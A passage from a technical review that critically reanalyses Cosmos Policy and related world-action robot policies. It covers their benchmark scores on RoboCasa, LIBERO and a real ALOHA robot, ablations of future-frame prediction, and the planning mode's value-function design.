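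Learning a kitchen task from 50 demonstrations therefore doesn't require a video model, but both VLAs had already trained on a great deal of robot data. Before its developers adapted it to RoboCasa, SLA trained on recordings of many different robots for about 110 hours on 48 H100s. That is about 5,300 GPU hours, more than three times as many as Cosmos Policy's entire RoboCasa training took. Cosmos Policy performed about as well after training on general video and the 50 demonstrations.

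Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. Kim and colleagues list π0 at 62.5%, while Lin and colleagues list it at 42.4%, a far larger difference than any between the leading models. Lin and colleagues' own system, World Pilot, feeds the predictions of Cosmos Policy into a VLA. It reached 65.5% on RoboCasa, slightly less than Cosmos Policy alone.

Some developers now use RoboCasa365, a newer set that also includes tasks with several steps. *ZimaBlue* (2026), a world action model from September, succeeded there in 78.1% of trials on single-step tasks and 49.5% across all 50 tasks. These results don't show whether ZimaBlue would beat Cosmos Policy's 67.1% on the original 24 tasks.

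### The ALOHA robot

Kim and colleagues gave their policy 101 trials across the four tasks on the real robot, which has two ViperX 300 S arms. About a third of the trials were out-of-distribution, meaning the conditions differed from those in the training data. They scored each trial out of 100, with partial credit for the parts of the task that the robot achieved.

| Task | Demonstrations | Familiar + out-of-distribution trials | Time limit | Points |
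|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the named object on a plate | 80 | 20 + 10 | 14 s | 50 for touching the right object, 50 for placing it |
| Fold a T-shirt | 15 | 12 + 8 | 64 s | 10 for each of ten stages, minus 10 if part of the shirt sticks out |
| Put five candies in a bowl | 45 | 15 + 10 | 44 s | 20 per candy |
| Put a candy in a ziploc bag | 45 | 20 + 6 | 44 s | 20 for each of five stages |

The five stages with the bag are gripping the slider, gripping the upper-left corner, opening the bag at least halfway, gripping the candy, and placing it inside.

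For the out-of-distribution trials, Kim and colleagues changed each task in a different way. They put the objects that went on the plate in less regular positions. They laid out a pink T-shirt that the policy had never handled, or surrounded a familiar one with other folded shirts. They moved most of the candies to one side, placed some behind the bowl, or used a smaller orange bowl. The new ziploc bag was blue and three quarters full instead of half full, so it slipped more easily from a weak grip.

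They ran four rivals on the same starting positions. OpenVLA-OFT+ is a variant of OpenVLA-OFT. The scores are averages out of 100:

| Policy | Plate | Shirt | Bowl | Ziploc bag | All four tasks | Familiar only | Out-of-distribution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 63.3 | 23.5 | 32.8 | 14.6 | 33.6 | 39.2 | 24.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT+ | 68.3 | 99.5 | 21.6 | 58.5 | 62.0 | 67.1 | 51.7 |
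| π0 | 85.0 | 98.5 | 71.2 | 56.9 | 77.9 | 81.3 | 71.7 |
| π0.5 | 98.3 | 99.5 | 95.2 | 61.5 | 88.6 | 87.8 | 92.5 |
| Cosmos Policy | 100.0 | 99.5 | 89.6 | 85.4 | 93.6 | 96.3 | 89.3 |

Cosmos Policy is clearly ahead of the first three. It leads π0.5 by 5.0 points, and the ziploc bag task accounts for all of that lead. Each task counts for a quarter of the average, so Cosmos Policy's 23.9-point advantage on the bag adds 6.0 points. The plate adds 0.4, the shirt adds nothing, and the bowl subtracts 1.4. Without the bag, π0.5 would lead by 97.7 to 96.4.

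Kim and colleagues' table shows Cosmos Policy outperforming all other methods on two of the four tasks, although they write that it did so on three. Folding the shirt was a three-way tie at 99.5, with each policy losing a total of ten points over 20 trials. On the plate task, Cosmos Policy's entire lead over π0.5 comes from one trial in which π0.5 earned 50 points instead of 100.

The result on the bag is more reliable. In 26 attempts of five stages each, Cosmos Policy completed 111 of 130 stages and π0.5 completed 80. Even if individual attempts varied as much as the averages allow, the standard error of the difference would be about 12 percentage points, half the size of the lead, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Kim and colleagues observed that π0.5 often missed the slider with its right arm or held the left side of the bag too loosely. This is the task with a tolerance of millimetres,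 so the result supports their view that Cosmos Policy is good at precise movements.

That advantage appears only with the familiar pink bag, where Cosmos Policy completed 86 of 100 stages and π0.5 completed 56. With the blue bag, Cosmos Policy completed 25 of 30 and π0.5 completed 24. π0.5 did much better with the blue bag than with the pink one, even though the blue bag was new to it and Kim and colleagues had chosen that bag to be harder. They do not explain this, and with only six blue-bag trials it may be due to chance.

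The candy bowl task tests whether a policy can commit to one of several equally good movements. OpenVLA-OFT+ often reached between two candies and got only 27 of 125 into the bowl. Kim and colleagues suspect this happened because its training teaches it to give one best guess. π0.5 did not have this problem and put 119 candies in the bowl, while Cosmos Policy put in 112. The paper's statement that Cosmos Policy handles such choices more reliably than the VLAs is therefore true for OpenVLA-OFT+ but not for π0.5.

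All of Cosmos Policy's misses with the bowl happened in the ten out-of-distribution trials, where it got 37 of 50 candies in and π0.5 got 45. That difference is why π0.5 leads out of distribution by 92.5 to 89.3, since the two policies are level on the plate and the shirt and one stage apart on the bag. Kim and colleagues acknowledge π0.5's advantage. There were too few trials to show that π0.5 generalises better, but these results give no sign that starting from video helps a policy handle new situations better than starting from images, text and robot data.

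### Scores and success rates

The 93.6% figure is the average share of each task that the robot completed, although Kim and colleagues call it an average success rate in their introduction. The two measures can differ widely because a robot earns points even for tasks it fails. For example, it gets 80 points if it opens the bag and picks up the candy but drops it on the table.

For the ziploc bag task, the scores limit how many times each policy could have finished. Cosmos Policy missed 19 stages in 26 attempts, so it finished between 7 times (27%), if each miss came in a different attempt, and 22 times (85%), if all the misses fell in four attempts. π0.5 missed 50 stages, so it finished between 0 and 16 times, or at most 62%. Because these ranges overlap, the scores alone aren't enough to tell which policy got the candy into the bag more often. Kim and colleagues chose points because a plain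 success rate loses detail, which is reasonable with so few trials, but someone who wants to use the robot would need both numbers.

### How the rivals trained

For the ALOHA comparison, Kim and colleagues trained Cosmos Policy and the three VLAs on the same demonstrations, each for 48 hours on eight H100s. They trained the much smaller Diffusion Policy, which has about 150 million parameters, for 48 hours on one H100.

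| Policy | Weight updates | Samples per batch | Samples in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT+ | 32,000 | 96 | 3 million |
| Cosmos Policy | 50,000 | 200 | 10 million |
| Diffusion Policy | 72,000 | 350 | 25 million |
| π0 and π0.5 | 400,000 | 256 | 102 million |

The models thus processed very different numbers of samples in the same training time. π0.5 went through ten times as many as Cosmos Policy and had already learned from large robot datasets, so lack of training can't explain its trouble with the bag. But OpenVLA-OFT+ processed less than a third as many samples as Cosmos Policy. It might have closed part of the gap with more time, since Kim and colleagues found that longer training generally improved the robots' movements.

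Chunk length could also matter. On ALOHA, the robot carried out about two seconds of movement before any of the policies received new images. In the LIBERO tests by Ide and colleagues, π0.5 succeeded in 85.7% of Object trials when the arm carried out 50 commands at a time and in 98.2% when it carried out ten. Shorter chunks do not always help. In another simulator, SimplerEnv, every model did worst with its shortest setting. But a policy that keeps losing its grip on a slider might well do better if it received new images more often. Kim and colleagues did not test this with π0.5.

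## Does learning to predict the future make the robot act better?

In direct mode, the control software discards the predicted images, so it isn't obvious that predicting them helps the robot. Any benefit could come from the network's video training before it was trained on robot data, or from the robot training, in which it has to predict future images as well as movements. It could also arise while the robot acts, because the network generates those images alongside each action chunk.

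Kim and colleagues removed the video pretraining in some experiments and the prediction targets in others, and the robot succeeded less often each time. They did not test a version that doesn't predict the future while acting, but other researchers have done so with related models. Skipping the prediction reduces performance only slightly when the test resembles the training data, but can reduce it a great deal in new surroundings.

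### Starting from a video model

To measure the effect of pretraining, Kim and colleagues also trained Cosmos Policy on LIBERO from random weights, with the same number of updates. Its average success rate fell from 98.5% to 94.6%. The drop was largest on the Long suite (97.6% to 88.6%) and smallest on the Object suite (100% to 98.9%).

The version without pretraining still performs about as well as π0 (94.2%), which was trained on a large robot dataset, and far better than Diffusion Policy (72.4%). A large enough network can evidently learn most of what LIBERO tests from the benchmark's own 2,000 demonstrations.

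Pretraining made more difference on the real robot. Without it, the score for folding a shirt fell from 99.5 to 80.8. The arms also moved so jerkily that Kim and colleagues thought prolonged use might damage them, so they stopped testing. As a result, they have no score without pretraining for the ziploc bag task, where Cosmos Policy had its clearest lead.

*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* reports much larger drops in success for a related policy built on Wan2.2, a video generator with five billion parameters. Starting the generator from random weights lowered the policy's success on LIBERO by 26 points in one configuration and 13 in another. Training length may explain part of the difference. The Wan2.2 policy trained on about 2.6 million samples and Cosmos Policy on about 77 million, so the version of Cosmos Policy that started from random weights had far more training to make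 up for it.

The results show that pretraining helps, but they don't test Kim and colleagues' hypothesis that video is better for pretraining than images and text, because none of these experiments compares the two. A vision-language model would also have supplied information that a randomly initialized network lacks, such as what a shirt looks like.

*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* comes closer to such a test, because it trains policies from both kinds of model with much the same method. A policy built on the video model Wan2.2 succeeded in 98.2% of LIBERO trials, and one built on the vision-language model Qwen3.5-2B in 96.6%. On LIBERO-Plus, a version of the benchmark with altered scenes, the Qwen policy scored 81.1% and the Wan policy 64.5%. The policies' architectures also differ, so these gaps don't measure the effect of pretraining alone. But a policy clearly doesn't have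 to start from a video model to do well.

### Training on the future

On RoboCasa, Kim and colleagues removed the additional training tasks one at a time, keeping compute and all other settings the same, and ran 3,600 trials of each version. Each row of the table also leaves out the tasks removed in the rows above it.

| Version | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full training | 67.1 |
| No value function samples: half policy, half world model | 66.6 |
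| No world model samples: all policy | 64.0 |
| Policy no longer learns to predict the value | 62.5 |
| Policy no longer learns to predict the future images and joint positions | 44.4 |

The difference between two of these scores has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so dropping the value function samples had no measurable effect. Dropping the world model samples lowered the score by 2.6 points, and dropping the value target lowered it by 1.5, which could still be chance. Dropping the future images and joint positions lowered it by 18.1 points.

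That last cut leaves an ordinary imitation policy that starts from a video model. It does worse than UVA (50.0%), which had no video pretraining but does learn to predict future frames. The designs differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that what a network learns from video doesn't carry over to a robot by itself, and that the robot training has to keep using it.

The images may not account for all 18 points. The same ablation also removed the future joint positions, which are closely tied to the movements the policy learns. Kim and colleagues did not test removing each one separately.

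A similar experiment on LIBERO lowered the success rate by only 1.5 points, from 98.5% to 97.0%. The policy samples trained the network to predict only actions, and the world model samples trained it to predict only the next state, without its value. World model samples still made up a quarter of each batch, so the network still learned to predict future images. The last RoboCasa version didn't train the network to predict anything about the future.

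LIBERO is also easier than RoboCasa, because its test scenes closely resemble its demonstrations, while every RoboCasa trial has objects that are new to the policy. Removing all training on the future lowered the Wan2.2-based policy's score by 1.8 points on LIBERO and 9.8 on LIBERO-Plus, which suggests that difficulty matters a good deal. If Cosmos Policy behaves similarly, even removing all of that training would have lowered its LIBERO score by only a few points.

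It is less certain why predicting images should improve movements. One plausible reason is that prediction gives the network more to learn from each recording. To predict where a mug will be in one second, the network must keep track of the mug, the gripper and the contact between them, and the same information helps it choose a movement. The task also resembles the original video training, so the network may overwrite less of what it learned there.

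Learning to predict the future does not always help, however. In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several additional training tasks on RoboCasa-GR1, a set of tabletop tasks for a simulated humanoid. Every combination they tried did worse than training on actions alone. But on LIBERO-Plus, learning to generate future video raised success from 78.0% to 81.2%. Most of the benefit appeared when the camera had moved, with no benefit when the robot's starting position or the layout of the objects had changed.

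The amount of training data may explain why Tang and colleagues' result on RoboCasa-GR1 differs so much from Kim and colleagues' result on RoboCasa. RoboCasa-GR1 has 24,000 demonstrations for 24 tasks, about twenty times as many per task as Cosmos Policy had. When a model has so many examples of the right movements, predicting future images adds less. The tests also differ, since Tang and colleagues used RoboCasa-GR1 to measure performance in familiar conditions.

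### Leaving out the future while acting

The software later discards the predicted images, but they can still affect the robot's movements. In direct mode, the action frame can use information from the partly denoised future frames at every denoising step.

One result suggests that Cosmos Policy doesn't need sharp images of the future to act well. It succeeded in 66.4% of RoboCasa trials with one denoising step and 67.1% with five, a difference within sampling error. One step from almost pure noise can produce only a rough average of the possible futures, so the model never has a sharp image to use when it generates the action frame. But the network still processes the future frames during that step, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen without them.

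Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, did leave them out. Their model, which appeared in March 2026, connects Wan2.2 to a separate action network with one billion parameters. Training minimises

L = L_act + λ · L_vid,

where L_act is the error in the movements, L_vid the error in the future video, and λ the weight of the video task. Both networks can use the current image, but a mask in the attention layers stops the action network from using the future frames. The robot can therefore run without them. The video network processes the current image once, and the action network generates a chunk from the result.

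The Fast-WAM paper compares its model with three variants that use the same video model and, as far as possible, the same training. The first generates the future and the actions together, much as Cosmos Policy does in direct mode. The second generates the future first and then the actions that fit it. The third runs exactly like Fast-WAM but was not trained on future video.

They tested all four on LIBERO and on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of about 50 tasks for two-armed robots, such as hanging up a mug or handing over a block. They trained on 2,500 RoboTwin demonstrations in tidy scenes and 25,000 in randomised ones, and ran 100 trials per task in each kind of scene. The table gives success rates in percent.

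| Variant | Future while acting | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | None | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Joint | Generated with the actions | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| Future first | Generated before the actions | 91.3 | 98.0 |
| No video training | None | 83.8 | 93.5 |

Dropping the video training lowered the average score by 8.0 points on RoboTwin and 4.1 on LIBERO, while skipping future prediction as the robot acted changed the averages by about one point at most. The pattern was the same when a real robot folded towels, where the version without video training succeeded in only 10% of attempts, far less often than the other three versions. Yuan and colleagues conclude that video prediction helps mainly by improving what the network learns in training.

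Fast-WAM and the two variants that generate the future have similar averages on RoboTwin, but their results differ widely on some tasks. On three tasks (opening a microwave, pressing a stapler and placing a can in a basket), Fast-WAM averaged 72%, the joint variant 32% and the future-first variant 47%. The version without video training averaged 67% on them, so generating the future seems to have hurt performance there. On the other 47 tasks, the joint and future-first variants averaged 94.3% and 94.1%, about a point more than Fast-WAM's 93.1%. Three tasks picked out after seeing the results are weak evidence, but similar averages don't mean that generating the future had no effect on the robot's behaviour.

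### Unfamiliar tasks and places

RoboTwin and LIBERO test a policy on the tasks it trained on. *iWAM* (Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues, November 2026) repeated the comparison on tasks and in places that were new to the policies. Its policies used the same video model as Fast-WAM and an action network of the same size. They trained on DROID, a collection of 95,000 recordings of a Franka Panda arm in 564 scenes.

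In three simulated tasks, such as putting a cube in a bowl, the version that generates the future before acting succeeded in 96.7% of trials and Fast-WAM in 9.2%. On a real robot, the success rates were 80.0% and 13.3%. When the real task was to put three blocks in a bowl, Fast-WAM placed at least one in 80% of trials but never all three. It sometimes handled objects unrelated to the instruction or gave up on the right object after one missed grasp.

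Kapoor and colleagues note that the video model could predict plausible futures in these new places. They argue that Fast-WAM's action network doesn't use this ability because it receives only features of the current image. When the video model generates a future first, the action network has a concrete picture of what should happen next.

Something besides not generating images of the future probably held Fast-WAM back, so the size of the gap needs some caution. Kapoor and colleagues trained Fast-WAM's two parts together, but trained the future-first version in two stages, with the video model first. They also tried two-stage training for Fast-WAM, but left the result out of the main comparison because it was worse. They don't report results on DROID for a future-first version with joint training. π0.5 doesn't generate images of the future either, yet it succeeded in 65.0% of the simulated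 trials, though it was trained on much more robot data.

The gap was much smaller on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects, positions, instructions or goals of LIBERO tasks. Kapoor and colleagues report that, averaged over the four kinds of change, the future-first version led by 51.6% to 44.5% with joint training and by 54.4% to 51.3% with two-stage training. On unchanged LIBERO tasks, it led by about one percentage point with either training method.

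Their own model, iWAM, obtains information about a particular future without generating the images. It relies on the fact that a video model of this type links each possible future to one particular pattern of noise. iWAM learns to jump between the two in a single step. In training, it converts the recorded future o into its noise pattern,

z = o + v(o, c),

where c is the current image and instruction, and v is the change that the network predicts. It then starts the jump back from z and passes the network's internal features to the action network. These features belong to the same future as the recorded movements. When the robot runs there is no recorded future, so iWAM draws z at random and makes the same jump once.

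| Test | Fast-WAM | Future first | iWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, unchanged | 97.6 | 98.5 | 99.0 |
| LIBERO-PRO, average of four changes | 51.3 | 54.4 | 54.0 |
| DROID, simulation | 9.2 | 96.7 | 93.3 |
| DROID, real robot | 13.3 | 80.0 | 85.0 |

The LIBERO rows show results from two-stage training, and iWAM's real-robot score comes from a variant that uses fewer denoising steps for the actions. With only 60 real trials per model, the difference between 80% and 85% means little. But iWAM does about as well as the version that fully generates images of the future, so the action network evidently doesn't need finished images.

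It does need the right future during training. In another variant, Kapoor and colleagues also drew the noise at random during training, so the features often pointed to a different future from the one the demonstrator produced. That variant did as well as the future-first version on LIBERO-PRO but succeeded in less than 3% of simulated DROID trials. DROID's recordings are much more varied, so a random future is less likely to match the recorded movements.

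### What the actions take from the future

Kapoor and colleagues did not test the joint arrangement that Cosmos Policy uses on DROID. Tang and colleagues came closer, training two pairs of policies that differ in whether the actions can draw on the generated future. In one pair, the policy with access is "bidirectional", meaning that actions and future can influence each other. Tang and colleagues classify Cosmos Policy as bidirectional too. In this pair, access to the future raised success on LIBERO-Plus by 14.9 points and lowered it on RoboCasa-GR1 by 4.0. In the other pair, with jointly generated actions and video, access raised success on LIBERO-Plus by 16.1 points and lowered it on RoboCasa-GR1 by 2.3.

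They then altered the generated future while the trained policies were running. Mixing noise into it changed the movements by less than 1% and barely affected success. Swapping its two parts, so that the later one came first, lowered success by 24 to 32 points on LIBERO-Plus and by 6 to 11 on RoboCasa-GR1. These policies were using the order of events but didn't need the details.

Cosmos Policy's good result with a single denoising step fits the finding that the details matter little. The finding about order is harder to apply because Cosmos Policy predicts only one future moment, not a sequence. It is therefore unclear whether its actions would worsen as much in new scenes without that prediction.

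### Predicting without pictures

Training a model to predict the future helps even if the model doesn't generate images. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* replaces Fast-WAM's video task with a simpler one. A small extra network, used only during training, learns to predict the output of a fixed encoder on the recorded future images. All the versions below act without generating a future.

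| Training of the Wan2.2-based policy | LIBERO (%) | LIBERO-Plus (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 95.3 | 45.6 |
| Actions and future video | 97.0 | 55.3 |
| Actions and features of the current image | 95.8 | 44.6 |
| Actions and features of future images | 97.5 | 55.6 |
| Actions and future images as compressed by the video encoder | 98.2 | 64.5 |

Predicting features of the current image didn't help this policy, so the gain comes from predicting the future, not just from having a second task. The best result may be slightly inflated, because the researchers compared several targets on the same test and picked the winner. But the simpler task did at least as well as video generation in both versions that used future images.

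Learning to predict the future also helps vision-language models control robots. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, added future prediction to the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B in four ways. In tidy RoboTwin scenes, the success rate rose from 52.3% to between 60.7% and 64.7%. The gains were 5.5 to 8.6 percentage points on short tasks and 16.5 to 26.3 on long ones. On a real robot, the average success rate over four tasks rose from 45.0% to between 56.3% and 73.8%.

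One of the four methods drops its predictor after training, so the finished policy is the same size as before. It scored highest on LIBERO, at 98.6%, and gained 10 points on RoboTwin. With moving objects, it raised success only from 10.6% to 11.9%, while the two methods that keep a separate predictor running reached 15.1% and 15.5%. Here too, learning to predict the future during training was enough for familiar, static tasks, but predicting while acting helped with harder ones.

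Some of the gain may have little to do with understanding how the world changes. In *VLANeXt Family*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) added the prediction of future images to a VLA. This raised its success rate on the Spatial part of LIBERO-Plus from 87.7% to 90.3%, but training took nearly three times the resources. A different addition reached 93.1% without predicting images and with almost no extra resources. It penalises errors in the slow, broad parts of a movement more than errors in its fast jitter.

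Policies already trained on a lot of robot data also have less to gain from learning to predict the future. When Ma and colleagues added the same four methods to π0.5, the average effect on RoboTwin ranged from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 3.3. The method that drops its predictor did the most harm, possibly because it changes features that π0.5 had learned from robot data. Cosmos Policy had no earlier robot training and few demonstrations, so it had a lot to gain from predicting the future. A policy with more robot data may see a much smaller drop than the 18 points on RoboCasa.

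## How does Cosmos Policy plan, and what did its makers measure?

In planning mode, the network must distinguish good action chunks from bad ones before the arm moves. Kim and colleagues found that training on demonstrations alone was not enough for this, so planning needs a second, retrained copy of the network.

### Learning what failure looks like

Because all the ALOHA demonstrations succeed, a network trained only on them tends to predict that the bag will open even when the gripper is a few millimetres off the slider. Kim and colleagues show an example in which the original network fails to predict that the gripper will lose the slider, while the retrained copy predicts the result more accurately. They describe the improvement only qualitatively, without error rates.

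Such optimistic predictions make planning useless. If the network predicts success for every chunk it compares, the chunks get nearly equal values and the choice between them is close to random.

The second copy therefore learned from 648 rollouts, which are recordings of trained policies attempting the tasks. Of these, 505 came from the main ALOHA comparison, in which five policies made 101 attempts each. Kim and colleagues then recorded 143 more attempts by Cosmos Policy at the ziploc bag task. They considered this task especially hard to predict because the arms block the cameras and a difference of millimetres can decide the outcome. Each extra attempt lasted 44 seconds or less, so together they took under two hours of robot movement, not counting time spent resetting the table.

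| Task | From the main comparison | Additional | Total | Share by Cosmos Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 150 | 0 | 150 | 20% |
| Shirt | 100 | 0 | 100 | 20% |
| Candy bowl | 125 | 0 | 125 | 20% |
| Ziploc bag | 130 | 143 | 273 | 62% |
| All | 505 | 143 | 648 | 38% |

Retraining starts from the finished ALOHA weights and updates all of them. World model samples and value function samples each make up 45% of a batch, and the policy's share drops from 50% to 10%.

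Kim and colleagues now hide the current state and the action chunk from the network when it estimates a value, so the estimate depends only on the state after the chunk.

The robot uses both sets of weights. The original set, which Kim and colleagues call the policy model, proposes the chunks. The retrained set, the planning model, predicts and evaluates their results. The planning model can still generate movements, but its model card, Nvidia's *Cosmos-Policy-ALOHA-Planning-Model-Predict2-2B*, advises against using it for that. Keeping the original policy also makes the experiment easier to interpret. The same weights propose the movements in both modes, so a better result in planning mode can't come from a policy that has learned from the rollouts.

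### One decision

Suppose a robot is holding the slider in its right gripper and the corner of the bag in its left, and must choose its next two seconds of movement.

The policy model first generates eight candidate chunks, each from different starting noise. One may pull the slider straight back, another may pull at an angle, and a third may close the gripper more firmly first. The planning model then uses the current state and each chunk to predict the camera images and joint positions two seconds later. It makes three predictions per chunk, each from fresh noise, because the same pull could end in more than one way. It then estimates the value of each predicted future five times.

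That makes 15 values per candidate. The software combines them into one score, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring chunk in full before the process starts again. In symbols, the robot picks candidate

i* = argmaxᵢ M(vᵢ,₁, …, vᵢ,₁₅),

where vᵢ,₁ to vᵢ,₁₅ are the values for candidate i and M is the rule that combines them.

One decision therefore involves 24 predicted futures and 120 value estimates. An attempt at the bag that uses the full 44 seconds of movement requires 22 decisions, or 528 futures and 2,640 value estimates. Even with eight H100s working in parallel, one for each candidate, each decision takes about five seconds. To limit the total planning time, Kim and colleagues have the robot finish each chunk rather than plan again halfway through.

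The search looks only one chunk ahead, so the value function has to account for everything after those two seconds. If a pull leaves the robot barely holding the slider, and the slider slips a second after the chunk ends, the planning model can catch the problem only if the weak grip already shows in the predicted images. Searching two chunks ahead would require comparing 8 × 8 = 64 sequences, and searching three ahead would require 512. Kim and colleagues leave deeper searches to future work.

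Planning also can't produce a movement that the policy model doesn't propose. If each proposal independently has a probability p of being good, at least one of the eight is good with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁸.

If each of eight candidates independently has a 30% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 94%. If each has only a 5% chance, it is 34%. Planning should therefore help most where the policy often gets a movement right but not reliably. It can't correct a mistake the policy always makes, because all eight candidates contain it.

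Choosing the highest of eight scores also favours candidates that the planning model overrates. If eight chunks are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score will be about 0.07 too high on average. That does no harm when the chunks are equally good, but when they differ, a bad chunk with a large enough error can beat a good one.

### The majority mean

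Kim and colleagues combine the 15 values with a rule they call the "majority mean". A fixed threshold divides the values into predictions of success and predictions of failure, and the software averages only the larger group. The table applies the rule to four invented candidates, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Candidate | 15 estimates | Plain mean | Majority mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | nine of 0.8, six of 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
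| B | all 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | thirteen of 0.8, two of 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| D | seven of 0.8, eight of 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.10 |

Two of candidate C's estimates are far below the others, perhaps because the network generated a garbled image or drew an unlucky value. They lower the plain mean to 0.71 but leave the majority mean at 0.80. Kim and colleagues prefer the majority mean because, they say, it resists outliers better than a plain mean when the estimates fall into two groups or vary widely.

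Candidate A shows the drawback of this scoring method. Six of its 15 estimates (40%) predict failure, yet it scores the same as C and higher than B, which has no estimates that predict failure. If A's low estimates are errors, A is the right choice. But if they reflect a real chance of the slider slipping, A's expected value is 0.52 and the robot should choose B.

The rule therefore works well when the estimates disagree because the network makes mistakes, but badly when they disagree because the outcome is uncertain. Kim and colleagues call the behaviour of the bag highly stochastic. They query the network repeatedly partly to represent several possible futures, but their rule then discards much of that information.

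The 15 estimates also aren't 15 independent opinions, since each group of five judges the same predicted future. If the value function is consistent, the majority mean amounts to a vote among three futures. Take a chunk that really has a one-in-three chance of losing the slider, and suppose the planning model predicts the slip exactly that often. At least two of the three futures then show the slip with probability

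3 · (1/3)² · (2/3) + (1/3)³ = 7/27 ≈ 26%.

The other 74% of the time, the chunk scores as if it carried no risk. Close votes also make the score unstable. If one of D's low estimates had been 0.8 instead of 0.1, its majority mean would have risen from 0.10 to 0.80, but its plain mean only from 0.43 to 0.47.

Kim and colleagues don't give the threshold, and a suitable one depends on how strongly they discount the values. With a discount factor of 0.998, as in the earlier example, even an attempt that will succeed gets labels below 0.5 until about 14 seconds before it ends. With a threshold of 0.5, all the estimates early in the attempt would count as failures, so the majority mean would equal the plain mean.

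### The test on the robot

Kim and colleagues tested planning on the candy bowl and the ziploc bag, because direct mode had already scored close to the maximum on the plate and the shirt. To leave more room for improvement, they started the robot from difficult positions, some similar to the demonstrations and others out-of-distribution. The scores below are the averages Nvidia lists, out of 100.

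| Task | Direct mode | Planning mode | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candies in bowl | 49 | 60 | 11 |
| Candy in ziploc bag | 70 | 84 | 14 |
| Average | 59.5 | 72 | 12.5 |

With the bowl, planning raised the average from about 2.5 of the five candies to 3. With the bag, it raised the average from 3.5 completed stages out of five to 4.2. Kim and colleagues observed that the robot avoided some of its earlier mistakes, such as losing its grip on the slider while opening the bag.

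Cosmos Policy's makers write that planning consistently improved success rates. But their scores again include partial credit, so they don't show how many more attempts ended with the candy in the bag.

The starting positions for the bowl must have been much harder than those in the main comparison, where direct mode scored 74 even in the out-of-distribution trials, more than the robot now scored with planning. For the bag, planning brought the score to 84, close to direct mode's 85.4 in the main comparison.

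The paper's text doesn't give the number of attempts used for these averages. The direct-mode score for the bowl implies at least seven, because fewer attempts with five candies each can't produce an average that rounds to 49. If the average is exactly 49, the number of attempts must be a multiple of 20.

The gain is uncertain. Suppose the robot made 20 attempts per task in each mode, and scores had a standard deviation of 30 points from one attempt to the next. The average gain of 12.5 points would then have a standard error of about 6.7 points, or about 9.5 points with ten attempts. Starting both modes from the same positions would reduce the error somewhat. Scores rose on both tasks by similar amounts, which makes a real benefit more likely than not, but the true gain could easily be half or one and a half times the reported figure.

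It was reasonable to test planning where direct mode struggles, since people would want to use it there. But the 12.5-point gain comes from difficult starting positions on two tasks, so it can't be added to the 93.6 average for all four.

The 648 rollouts are new robot data, more than three times as many recordings as the original 185 demonstrations. Kim and colleagues used them for planning, but they could also have trained the policy itself on the successful rollouts and run it in direct mode, without any search. They don't report testing this, so their results don't show whether planning is the best use of the extra data.

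### Judging the result or judging the movement

A robot can choose between chunks without predicting the future. A network can estimate Q(s, a), the value of carrying out chunk a in the present state s, instead of V(s′), the value of the later state. It then takes the current images and a proposed pull on the slider as input and outputs the value directly.

The same architecture can learn either V(s′) or Q(s, a), depending on which frames are hidden during training. Kim and colleagues hide the present state and the action chunk for V(s′), and the later state for Q(s, a). Planning with Q(s, a) skips a stage of the search because it needs no predicted images.

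They tested both on the robot, and V(s′) performed better overall. They attribute this to V(s′) being able to use what the world model has learned about how things move, which helps it get more out of limited data. They expected an accurate Q(s, a) to be hard to learn from so few rollouts. They suspect that it overfits, meaning that it memorises the training examples, because its input is larger, with the 700 numbers of the chunk added to the images and joint positions that V(s′) also uses.

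The structure of the data supports the first part of this explanation. Given the time limits for each task, the 648 rollouts contain at most about 13,000 non-overlapping chunks, each of which gives the world model a complete example with images from before and after. The value function has only 648 final outcomes to learn from. Planning with V(s′) leaves the hard part, predicting what a movement will do, to the world model, which has far more examples and started as a video generator, so the value function only has to judge whether the predicted scene is promising.

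Kim and colleagues didn't test this explanation by varying the number of rollouts. If they are right, Q(s, a) should catch up with V(s′) as the data grow. Q(s, a) also has the advantage of not relying on the predicted image, whose errors carry over into V(s′). For example, if the image wrongly shows the gripper still holding the slider, even a perfect value function will give the action chunk a high value.

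### Whose rollouts?

Kim and colleagues describe the rollouts in two ways that don't match. In explaining the method, they write that using two sets of weights ensures that the planning model learns from "on-policy data collected by the original policy", meaning attempts by the same policy that later proposes the chunks. In reporting the experiment, they write that 505 of the 648 rollouts came from "all policies", and Nvidia likewise describes the rollouts as coming from various methods. Only 244 of the 648, or 38%, are attempts by Cosmos Policy.

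Which policy produced a trial matters little to the world model, because the way the slider responds to the gripper doesn't depend on which network sent the command. Failures by weaker policies are even useful. In the 125 bowl trials of the main comparison, the five policies missed 237 candies in total, and Cosmos Policy accounted for only 13 of them. With only Cosmos Policy's own trials, the planning model would have had very few failures to learn from on that task.

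The value function is more sensitive to the source of the data, because a value is the expected reward if a particular policy continues from a given state. Suppose that, once the robot has gripped the slider, Cosmos Policy earns 0.9 on average and Diffusion Policy 0.3. A network that learns equally from both will predict about 0.6, which is wrong for either. The error matters only when it differs among the eight candidates, which it sometimes will. OpenVLA-OFT+ often reached between two candies and missed both, so its recordings could train the network to give low values to scenes that Cosmos Policy handles well. On the bowl task, four fifths of the rollouts come from other policies.

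### Had the planning model seen the test positions?

All five policies in the main comparison started from the same positions, so the 505 rollouts include one attempt by each policy from each position. If the planning test reused some of these positions, the planning model had already learned from several attempts that started there. It might then have partly memorized what goes wrong from those positions instead of predicting it.

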